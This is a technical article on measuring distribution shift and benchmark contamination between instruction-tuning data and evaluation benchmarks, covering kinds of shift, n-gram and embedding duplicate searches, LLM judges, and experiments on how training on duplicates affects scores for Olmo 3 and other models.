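# Measuring distribution shift between instruction-tuning data and evaluation benchmarks

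## What is being compared: training data, benchmarks and kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later test or use it on. The language models behind chat assistants learn first from a very large body of text, then from instructions with example answers, and usually also from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Developers then score the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A high score may reflect general ability or practice on very similar material. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much the benchmark differs from the training data.

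For years researchers mostly assumed the distance between training and test data instead of measuring it. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts studies by the kind of shift they test, and its "assumed shift" category covers studies in which researchers claim a shift between training and test data without checking it. Some of these researchers had no access to the training data, while others had access but published no analysis. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, make the same complaint about later robustness tests.

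### The data at each stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of an open model's training, and the Allen Institute for AI released the data used in each. Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These are small next to commercial systems, but much of the recent work on this subject uses them because outsiders can search their training data.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which the team chose mainly for mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage for long documents. Each item in these stages is a document. For example, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez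 and colleagues (2026) found that the midtraining data included a Python function that flattens nested lists, with a few lines of comment on its input and output. These stages produce the base model, which continues text competently but has had little practice in answering requests.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), supplies that practice through prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Many of these examples come from WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for consenting to the use of their data. In one example, the user writes "Make up sentences with this word: impartial", and the OpenAI model's reply serves as the answer.

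Preference tuning trains a model to favour a chosen answer to a prompt x over a rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which works on the pairs directly. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so the preference label records which model wrote the text. A reward model is a separate model trained on such pairs to judge new answers. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) train reward models as classifiers that predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. In one of their simplified items, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and it mentions a $100 reward for using them anyway. A good reward model should score "dog" above "DOG".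 Many of the reward models they tuned on ordinary instruction data failed on items like this.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training, reinforcement learning, uses data that contains no answers for the model to copy. The model writes several of its own, and a program checks them by comparing a mathematical result with a reference, running code against test cases, or determining whether the answer meets the constraints in the prompt. For open conversation, an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares other models' answers) rates each answer from 0 to 1.

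Benchmarks largely share the same scoring methods. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, such as "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", and a solution is correct if it passes the tests. When a question has no single right answer, as in the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares two models' answers and the benchmark reports a win rate.

### Two instruments: embeddings and perplexity

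An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, that a separate model computes for a text so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. Embeddings make very large searches practical: Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text in roughly two days on eight processors. They also show that cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to duplication. For each problem in two coding benchmarks, they took the closest 0.1% of training items and had a language model decide which were semantic duplicates, meaning differently worded items from which a model could learn to solve the test problem. Almost none of the least similar items in this group were duplicates, compared with between 60% and 85% of those with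 a cosine above 0.8. A vector combines topic, wording and format, so two texts can be close for any of these reasons. The scale also depends on the embedding model, so a cosine of 0.8 may indicate different degrees of similarity in different models.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens w₁ … w_T it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1})). If the model gives each token in the text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a uniform choice among twenty tokens. To measure shift, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tune a model on one set of prompts and compute its perplexity on another. A high value means that the model predicts the second set poorly after training on the first. The method needs no embedding model and no labels, but the result also depends on the model's earlier training, including its pretraining text.

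### Prompt shift, response shift and labelling shift

Write P for the distribution from which the training items come and Q for the one from which the benchmark items come. An item has a prompt x and an answer y, and its probability splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the distribution of prompts, and P(y|x) is the distribution of answers to a given prompt. Q factors the same way, and a shift is a difference between P and Q in one or both factors.

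Prompt shift occurs when P(x) ≠ Q(x). Seegmiller and Preum give a real example from WildChat. An early user asks for sentences with the word "impartial", while a user some months later tells the model to act as a prompt generator for an image program and follow a set structure and a list of guidelines. The later prompt differs in topic, length and number of constraints. Often, only the proportions of different types of prompt change. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this sub-population shift, where the data mixes K types of item and the mixture weights change from α₁ … α_K to β₁ … β_K while each type stays the same. A coding benchmark compared with a general instruction mix is close to an extreme case, with code having a weight of perhaps 0.1 in training and 1 in the test.

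The factor P(y|x) is harder to handle, because with free text it hides two different questions: what answers people or models write, and what answers count as good. It helps to add a verdict v, such as "correct" or "preferred", and to split once more:

P(x, y, v) = P(x) P(y|x) P(v|x, y)

Response shift is a difference in P(y|x), the answers themselves. Suppose the prompt is "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its speed in km/h?" The response in the training data is a page of working, several checks and then 80, while the benchmark's reference answer is just "80". The prompt and the standard of correctness are the same, but a model that imitates the page of working can lose marks if the scoring program expects a bare number or cuts off long answers. Differences of form can matter a good deal. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems,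 had leaked into their midtraining data, yet a training run without the leaked items scored better than one with them. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and traced it to formatting, because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the problems in the evaluation. A measure based only on the problems' content would have found no distance between the two and would have suggested an inflated score.

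Labelling shift is a difference in P(v|x, y), meaning that the same answer to the same prompt gets a different verdict. In an example from the 2022 review, a prompt asks whether the product review "it doesn't run" is positive or negative. The right answer is "negative" in a dataset of software reviews but "positive" in a dataset of mascara reviews. The right verdict can also change over time. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions words that once expressed disapproval and later became slang for something good. Labelling shift is very common in preference data, because the verdict depends on who is judging and what instructions they are given.

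The standard vocabulary of machine learning covers the same ground less finely, and its users do not agree on it.

| Term in the literature | What changes | What stays the same | For instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The prompts | The answers, given the prompt | Prompt shift alone |
| Concept shift | The answers, given the prompt | The prompts | Response shift, labelling shift or both |
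| Full shift | Both | Neither | Prompt shift together with another |
| Prior probability shift | The overall frequency of each label | The inputs, given the label | Mostly of use for classification tasks |

"Label shift" has two meanings. The 2022 review uses it for concept shift, while the 2021 thesis uses it for what *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists as prior probability shift. A claim of robustness to "label shift" may therefore refer to either.

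Whether a difference counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what one includes in x. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the point formally, since covariate shift is defined for a particular set of input features and may no longer hold if some of them are dropped. For a language model, stating in the prompt that the review is about mascara removes the disagreement over "it doesn't run" and leaves either a prompt shift or no shift. A reward model's input is the prompt together with the answers, so response shift, such as longer or better-written answers, is covariate shift for that model, and only labelling shift is concept shift.

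A poor result means different things under prompt shift and labelling shift. Under prompt shift the correct behaviour stays the same, so a drop in score means the model failed to carry an ability over. Under labelling shift no model could do well from its training data alone, because that data taught the opposite. The 2021 thesis gives the hypothetical example of a two-class task in which every label flips. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* makes the general point that no method is robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. A drop in score under labelling shift is therefore not evidence that a model lacks robustness.

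Labelling shift is hard to detect in free text because the formulas compare labels at the same input x, and two collections of text seldom share a prompt. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by pairing inputs from the two datasets using optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Its definition of concept shift then compares the label distributions across the matched pairs, allowing for labels that vary between annotators. With prompts, the result would depend on the quality of the matches. If a benchmark prompt is paired with a training prompt that contains a different question, a difference between their answers is not evidence of labelling shift.

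### Decisions before measuring

The prompt is the smallest unit of comparison and the easiest to handle, but comparing prompts alone cannot reveal response shift. Comparing prompts and answers together can, but when an answer is much longer than its prompt, an embedding of the whole text will mostly describe the answer. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one ranked above the other, so a single vector for the pair loses the ranking unless the analyst takes care to keep it.

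The unit can also be the task, meaning a type of problem rather than a particular one, and the choice between prompts and tasks can reverse a finding. Ettinger and colleagues built the instruction-following prompts for reinforcement learning out of constraints from IFEval, a benchmark that checks such constraints by program, and from the training part of a newer benchmark, IFBench. The prompts can all be new and still use the types of constraint that IFEval tests. Comparing prompts would then show some distance between the training data and IFEval, while comparing tasks would show hardly any. The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench. The overlap need not be the cause of that gap, because every other model in the same comparison also did better on IFEval, including models with quite different training.

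The training data also differs by stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the data for the non-reasoning Olmo 3, which has about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Tool use, where the model calls outside functions, accounts for 227,579 of the SFT examples (about 11%) and none of the preference pairs. One set of prompts with exact formatting constraints makes up between 6% and 7% of the SFT examples and about 23% of the preference pairs. A function-calling benchmark is therefore close to the SFT data but far from the preference data, so a claim about its distance from the training data is ambiguous unless it specifies the stage.

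Then there is repetition. Should an item that the model saw sixteen times count once or sixteen times? In the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 752,997 of some 2.27 million examples are mathematics items from a single source, and that source repeats each prompt sixteen times with different solutions. By examples they are a third of the data. By distinct prompts there are only about 47,000 of them. One can write the choice as a weight wᵢ for each item, so that

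P_w(x) = Σ wᵢ·1[xᵢ = x] / Σ wᵢ

with wᵢ = 1 for distinct prompts, or wᵢ equal to the number of times the item took part in training. Repeating everything equally changes nothing, since the factor cancels. Two passes over the SFT data therefore leave its distribution alone, but they do double its weight if the analyst pools it with preference data that the model saw once.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count, because a model can answer a prompt during training and learn nothing from it. In Olmo 3's method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If all the answers succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt does not change the model. *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting training data, therefore picks its examples of seen data only from prompts with a non-zero advantage. A list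 of the prompts in the dataset overstates what the model learned from, and an outsider cannot correct it without the training logs.

The other side of the comparison, Q, can be the benchmark itself or the use it represents. If Q is the benchmark, its items are the whole population, and the distance describes only those few hundred or few thousand texts. If Q is actual use, the items are only a sample, probably a skewed one. The distance between the benchmark and actual use then matters too, because training data can be close to the benchmark but far from what users ask. Seegmiller and Preum leave benchmarks out and use WildChat prompts from later months, other user groups and other places as Q. These prompts still cover only part of actual use, because they are all in English, include only the first message of each conversation, and come from people who had agreed to share their data.

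To tell whether a distance is large, readers also need to know how large it would be without any shift. Two random samples of one dataset never match exactly, and the distance between them is the random-split baseline. Seegmiller and Preum computed theirs from 72 randomly drawn pairs of datasets.

### Coverage is not similarity

Suppose a benchmark has 500 school arithmetic problems, and a training set has 2,000 arithmetic problems of the same kind and 98,000 requests for essays, translations and code. If each benchmark problem has a close counterpart among the 2,000, the training set covers the whole benchmark, although only 2% of the training items resemble it.

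These are two fractions with different denominators. Let t₁ … tₙ be the training items, b₁ … bₘ the benchmark items, s a similarity and τ the threshold above which two items count as close:

coverage = share of the bⱼ for which maxᵢ s(tᵢ, bⱼ) ≥ τ

resemblance = share of the tᵢ for which maxⱼ s(tᵢ, bⱼ) ≥ τ

Adding 900,000 more essay requests to the example lowers resemblance to 0.2% and leaves coverage at 100%. Resemblance can also be high while coverage is low. A training set containing only fraction problems, tested on a benchmark where one problem in ten is about fractions, has a resemblance of 100% and a coverage of 10%. Any measure that compares two whole sets, such as the distance between their average embeddings, behaves more like resemblance, because the bulk of the data determines it.

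Real training data shows the same pattern as the arithmetic example, even more strongly. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem, but they estimate that such duplicates make up only about 4 in 10,000 items. The corpus as a whole is therefore far from MBPP, even though it covers every MBPP problem. Measured coverage also depends on how thorough the search is. For problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, the closest match was a duplicate in 28.4% of cases, while a search through the hundred closest matches in each training dataset found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems, so a low coverage figure from a shallow search is weak evidence of distance.

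### What pretraining does to "out of distribution"

A benchmark item that appears nowhere in the instruction data may still be common in the pretraining text. Clymer and colleagues stress that fine-tuning data is a small part of all training data, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model has already learned. One of the works they cite reports that InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, followed Spanish and programming instructions remarkably well although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either. Spanish was far out of distribution relative to the instruction data, but presumably not relative to everything the model had been trained on. Pretraining can also explain poor results. Clymer and colleagues note that a tuned model may do badly in Spanish because its pretraining data contained little Spanish, rather than because of a fault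 in the tuning.

The training stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. They used about 1.45 million documents from the SFT set of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 14.8 million from Flan, a collection that uses templates to turn existing datasets into instructions. Together these make up about 6% of the midtraining tokens. For one of their synthetic sources, they also generated a hundred new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. A comparison that uses only Olmo 3's official SFT data leaves out all of this data.

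Pretraining may also make perplexity less useful for measuring shift. In Seegmiller and Preum's results, perplexity for the shifted prompts stayed closer to its random baseline than their other measures did. They suspect that the model had been pretrained on such varied text that even unfamiliar prompts had low perplexity. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how perplexity works. Performance still fell on the shifted prompts, so a perplexity close to the baseline does not guarantee a stable score.

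A good score on an unusual benchmark does not have to come from the instruction data. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned models on MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models did better in most categories and at most sizes. With eight worked examples, the instruction-tuned models reached comparable accuracy, which suggests that they had kept the ability and that tuning had changed the prompting needed to elicit it. A reader who saw only the instruction-tuned models' scores could credit the instruction data with an ability that the base models already had and that tuning, if anything, made harder to elicit.

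None of this can be checked for closed models, because their developers disclose neither the pretraining text nor the instruction data. Open models only partly solve the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining mix. The defensible claim is therefore relative, for example that a benchmark is out of distribution with respect to a given SFT set. A study can hold pretraining constant by fine-tuning the same base model on two different instruction sets, one of them from the benchmark's own distribution. The pretraining text alone then can't explain a difference between the two resulting models.

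### Three reasons to measure

People measure the distance between instruction-tuning data and benchmarks for three reasons, and a measure that suits one can be useless for another. Someone looking for leaked items needs to search item by item and get back the matching pairs for inspection. A distance between whole datasets won't reveal the leaks, because duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000 barely change it. One copy in the training data is enough to flag an item, so how often the model saw it matters little at this stage.

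To explain a score, the analyst also has to show that closeness to the training data affected it, which means accounting for exposure, the form of the answers and the base model's own score. Similarity alone will mislead. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training items that were closest to benchmark items without duplicating them, and benchmark scores did not improve, although a chart of nearest-neighbour similarity for the same data would have seemed to explain the scores.

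A measure used to predict a model's performance on a new dataset has to work on prompts alone, because the model hasn't been scored on that dataset yet and reference answers are often missing. The measure also has to summarise the whole dataset in one number that rises and falls with performance across many pairs of training and test data. A single benchmark gives only one data point, which cannot show whether the measure and performance are related. Seegmiller and Preum built 192 pairs to test for this relationship.

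## Finding training items that duplicate benchmark items

A search for leaked items has to compare every benchmark item with every training item. The 257 test problems of MBPP and the 2.1 million SFT examples of the non-reasoning Olmo 3 form over 500 million pairs, too many for people to read. The usual procedure is to compare words and embeddings across the whole corpus, which takes little compute, and pass only the closest pairs to an LLM judge. People then check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

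### Exact and n-gram matching

Exact matching removes differences of case, punctuation and spacing and then looks for identical texts. It is fast, its matches are rarely wrong, and it still finds duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) reports a ZebraLogic score, and has since fixed this. The team had concentrated its filtering on midtraining, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, although reinforcement learning comes after midtraining.

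An exact match fails as soon as the copy differs by one word or sits inside a longer prompt. N-gram matching looks instead for shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A common score is containment:

c = (n-grams of the benchmark item that also occur in the training item) / (all n-grams of the benchmark item)

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) uses runs of 8 and 13 words and treats a pair as suspicious when c reaches 0.5. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, takes about twenty evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them. Older filters mostly use longer runs. In the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, the reported values of n range from 10 to 20, most often 13.

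A small example shows what such a filter can and cannot find. Problem 297 of MBPP reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." It has ten words and therefore three 8-grams:

- write a function to flatten a given nested
- a function to flatten a given nested list
- function to flatten a given nested list structure

One of Olmo 3's post-training prompts begins "Given a nested list of integers, write a function flatten_list(nested_list)" and goes on to ask for a flat list of all the integers in their original order. A programmer would call this the same exercise. With flatten_list counted as one word, the overlap looks like this:

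| n | Distinct n-grams in the MBPP problem | Also in the training prompt | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | – | undefined |

The longest sequence of words the two texts share is "write a function", which is common in Python exercises.

Replacing a single word can have the same effect. The word "flatten" is in all three 8-grams, so replacing it with "unnest" in an otherwise exact copy lowers c from 1 to 0. Replacing "structure" changes only one 8-gram and lowers c to 0.67. With n = 13, the question is too short to contain any n-grams, so a filter that checks only questions would miss even an exact copy unless it had a separate rule for short items.

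Lowering n finds more rewordings but also more coincidences. Even with 8-word phrases, Chang and colleagues got 11,874 candidate matches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They traced these to generic testing code in a single task and kept the examples. The decon tool, which Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3, reduces such errors by scoring the question, answer and supporting passage separately. The version in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, also weights rare n-grams more heavily than common ones and requires a closer match for short items. For open-ended writing tasks, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts a partial match only if the two prompts also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the choice of settings as a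 largely empirical trade-off between losing useful data and missing duplicates.

### Embedding retrieval

Embeddings can find pairs that share meaning without sharing phrases. The analyst embeds both collections and, for each benchmark item, retrieves the training items with the highest cosine similarity. Comparing whole texts can miss a short question inside a long prompt, so NVIDIA cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and takes the highest similarity between a window from one text and a window from the other.

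Embedding similarity can find many duplicates that n-gram overlap misses. In mathematics and science benchmarks, Chang and colleagues found 26 contaminated pairs by matching 8-word phrases, then another 42 by reading the pairs with high embedding similarity. To compare the two methods, NVIDIA altered the questions in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks for agents at a command line) and GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) in thirteen ways, from scrambling characters to paraphrasing and translating, and mixed in unaltered questions from similar benchmarks as distractors. At thresholds that flagged no distractors, n-gram overlap recovered 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and embedding similarity recovered 61.2%.

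The right cosine threshold depends on the embedding model. With the model that Spiesberger and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and the rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. NVIDIA uses a different, smaller model and sends pairs to its judge if their similarity is at least 0.75. Someone using a third model would have to label a sample of pairs across the whole similarity range to see where duplicates start to appear.

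Retrieving a fixed number of neighbours for each benchmark item avoids the need for a similarity threshold, but it returns neighbours even when none are duplicates, so someone still has to read the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3 data for neighbours of items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories. The closest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and they found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. For ZebraLogic, apart from the copies, most close neighbours were much easier puzzles of the same kind.

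### The judge and its validation

A language model usually decides whether a training item duplicates a benchmark item. NVIDIA uses Claude Opus 4.6, which labels pairs of one training prompt and one benchmark question. Direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and problems that differ only in surface details but are solved by the same method count as contamination, but a shared topic or format does not. The model also rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the training item would give. NVIDIA removes training items with a contamination label and a rating of 3 or more. About 3% of the judged pairs met both conditions.

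The judge found 87.5% of the disguised questions for Terminal-Bench and 79.1% for GPQA, with one false alarm among 12,763 distractors. With all three signals combined, NVIDIA recovered over 93% of paraphrases on both benchmarks. Results were worse for translated GPQA questions (79.4%) and for questions that another model had rewritten in more general terms (73.6% and 65.0%). This kind of test is easy to run and the right answers are known, but real contamination may not resemble the thirteen alterations. The judge also cannot catch pairs that the earlier steps failed to retrieve, and NVIDIA's pipeline scores only the problem statement, so it cannot detect a leaked set of answers.

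Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the benchmark problem was a special case of the training problem, and it labelled at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. They also report how well the judge agreed with itself over ten runs on the same pairs, with a kappa of 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, but this does not show whether its labels were correct.

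False positives matter more than their low rate suggests, because the headline figure is usually the share of benchmark items with *at least one* duplicate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of non-duplicates and reads k candidates for an item that has no duplicate. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^k

which is 63% for f = 1% and k = 100. Spiesberger and colleagues read 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets. They had a stronger model recheck everything the first judge flagged, which should remove many errors, and none of the completely unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample produced a false flag. But there were only 23 such pairs, too few to tell a rate of zero from one of a few percent. They call their figures lower bounds because the judge misses more than it invents. For the number of duplicate pairs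 that is reasonable. For the number of affected benchmark items it is less certain.

### What the search of Olmo 3 found

Spiesberger and colleagues used this procedure to get the coverage figures mentioned earlier, 75.9% for CodeForces and 100% for MBPP. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled pairs among the closest 0.1% were duplicates, so the result does not depend on a few judgements. CodeForces problems typically had only a few duplicates each, so the CodeForces figure depends more on the judge. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

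When run over the confirmed duplicates, the filters of several published models removed few of them. The rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed the most CodeForces pairs, at 6.5%. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% and Olmo 3's own pipeline 5.8%. No filter removed as much as 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures somewhat understate how well string matching works, because the Olmo team had already filtered some of this data and removed the easy cases. Still, a statement that 13-gram overlaps were removed is almost no evidence about whether reworded duplicates remain.

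### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates does not show that they changed a score. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks into halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. If a model merely memorises, its score should improve only on the seen half. They also tested each model on a control benchmark meant to measure a related ability.

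The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects, each generated from a tree of facts. Their duplicates either retell the story from the same tree or change branches that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, language models reworded the puzzles and sometimes also replaced the categories (shapes for colours). Some versions have shuffled clues. For MBPP, a model reworded each task and wrote different working code. The semantic duplicates in the table are the most heavily altered versions for MuSR and the plain paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

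| Accuracy in % | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies, seen / unseen half | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen half | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar SFT items that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Control benchmark, before | 28.3 (TrueDetective) | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
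| Control benchmark, after semantic duplicates | 29.8 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 21 points on both the seen and unseen halves, even when the model trained on exact copies of the seen items. Memorizing particular stories can't explain the gain on the unseen half, so the model must have learned something about MuSR stories in general, perhaps how the generator distributes clues. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that training on duplicates of some items improves performance on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

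The "not related benchmarks" half of that definition has much weaker support. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model that can barely do a task may not show an improvement in the underlying skill. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions and has little to do with logic grids. HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, is the only one of the three controls that could have revealed a broader gain, because it is closely related to its benchmark and scores on it are well above chance. The HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points, so it did reveal a broader gain. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge all three problems and call an unchanged control score weak evidence against transfer.

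About half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many "unseen" items were not new to the model. Semantic duplicates barely helped on this benchmark, and the version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by about 9 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the training items too different from the real puzzles.

The worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, may also have contributed to the gains. Accuracy after training on exact MuSR copies was 87.1% with these solutions and 82.5% with solutions written by GPT-4.1 mini, so part of the improvement depends on the solutions rather than the problems.

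Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the null result for similar but non-duplicate items that topical similarity alone is not the cause. The strength of this evidence varies by benchmark. The MuSR run hardly tests the effect of similar material, because the nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of only 0.4. The ZebraLogic score fell by 14 points, which suggests that training on easy puzzles did harm. MBPP offers the fairest comparison. Similar items raised its score by 2.4 points, while duplicates raised it by 7.2 points on the unseen half. Each of those scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between the two gains is suggestive at best.

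### A realistic dose

The researchers also fine-tuned on a mixture closer to real training data than duplicates alone. They estimated a rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items from MBPP, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates (0.4 × 0.001). They then applied this rate to each of 125 items from MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched, by replacing 500 of 10,000 SFT examples with semantic duplicates, four per item. One comparison run used the clean set, and another used exact copies instead of semantic duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the 125 unseen MuSR items after ten passes through the data.

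| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference from the clean run was statistically significant. Training on exact copies raised them about as much in the Qwen models, which also scored 99% and 100% on the seen items.

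However, ten passes is a lot compared with the three that Chang and colleagues used. After five passes, the Olmo model showed no benefit on unseen items, while Qwen3 had gained about 5 points and Qwen3.5 almost 13. Part of the Olmo model's later advantage came from the clean run's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The experiment may also use an unrealistically high share of duplicates. Its rate of four in 10,000 is for each test item, so duplicates of 125 items make up 5% of the training set. At the same rate, duplicates of MBPP's 257 problems would make up about a tenth of all training items, unless many items duplicate several problems. That seems high for a corpus made up mostly of other material. MBPP's short, standard exercises are also about the most likely of any benchmark's to recur by chance. The experiment is good evidence that training on a set with 5% duplicates raises scores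 on items the model never saw, but whether real training data contains that many duplicates of a harder benchmark remains open.

Another way to look for an effect of duplicates on scores is to remove them. *MegaScience* (2025) reports scores for models trained on four science datasets before and after an LLM-based filter removed contaminated questions. Scores mostly fell for three of the datasets and rose for the fourth. The largest drop was for SCP-116K, at 1.3 to 1.9 points on each reported measure. *MegaScience* interprets the drops as confirmation that the filter had found contamination, but they could also come from losing useful training material. Training on the datasets with the same number of questions removed at random would help to distinguish these explanations.

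### Current practice, and two denominators

Three reports from 2026 show how far current practice differs.

| | Nemotron 3.5 | Rufus-Air | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data described | SFT and reinforcement learning prompts | SFT conversations; prompts for reinforcement learning | Pretraining corpus, including instruction data |
| String matching | 8- and 13-grams | 8-grams | 8-grams, rare ones weighted more |
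| Embedding search | All 30 benchmarks | Mathematics and knowledge benchmarks | None |
| Final decision | LLM judge | Overlap score; people for close embedding matches | Overlap score of 0.85 or more |
| Removed | 20,671 samples (0.09%) | 4,187 of 9.01 million SFT samples (0.05%) | 88,625 documents, with two datasets still to finish |
| Benchmark items affected | 1,808 (6.0%) | No overall share | Matches per benchmark, not distinct items |

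Only NVIDIA's method looks for reworded duplicates across all the benchmarks it checks. Chang and colleagues look for them only where they consider leakage most likely, and they concede that their filters cannot rule it out. Their list of benchmarks for the SFT data also omits some for which they report scores, including LiveCodeBench and BrowseComp. K2-Horizon's developers state that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items. They generated 259 million programming tasks for pretraining, but their filter removed only 24 documents for matching MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Given the Olmo 3 results, this low count is not evidence that reworded MBPP problems are rare in the corpus.

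NVIDIA's two percentages are, in effect, resemblance and coverage for the same matches. Of some 23 million training samples, 0.09% matched a benchmark question, which sounds negligible. Those samples matched 6.0% of about 30,000 benchmark questions, an average of eleven samples for each. The first figure tells the developers how much data they lose by filtering. Only the second says anything about the scores. If a share m of a benchmark has duplicates in the training data, and the model would have answered a share a of those items correctly anyway, then getting them all right adds at most

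m(1 − a)

to the score. Improvements on the other items, as in the MuSR experiments, would come on top.

Even the 6.0% is an average over benchmarks with very different match rates. MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, supplied 1,254 of the 1,808 matched questions, while eight benchmarks had no matches. A quarter of the MATH-500 questions had matches. With m = 0.25 and a = 0.8, duplicates could have added up to 5 points to a MATH-500 score if NVIDIA had left them in. Some of the duplicates had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, so they shared almost no n-grams with the benchmark.

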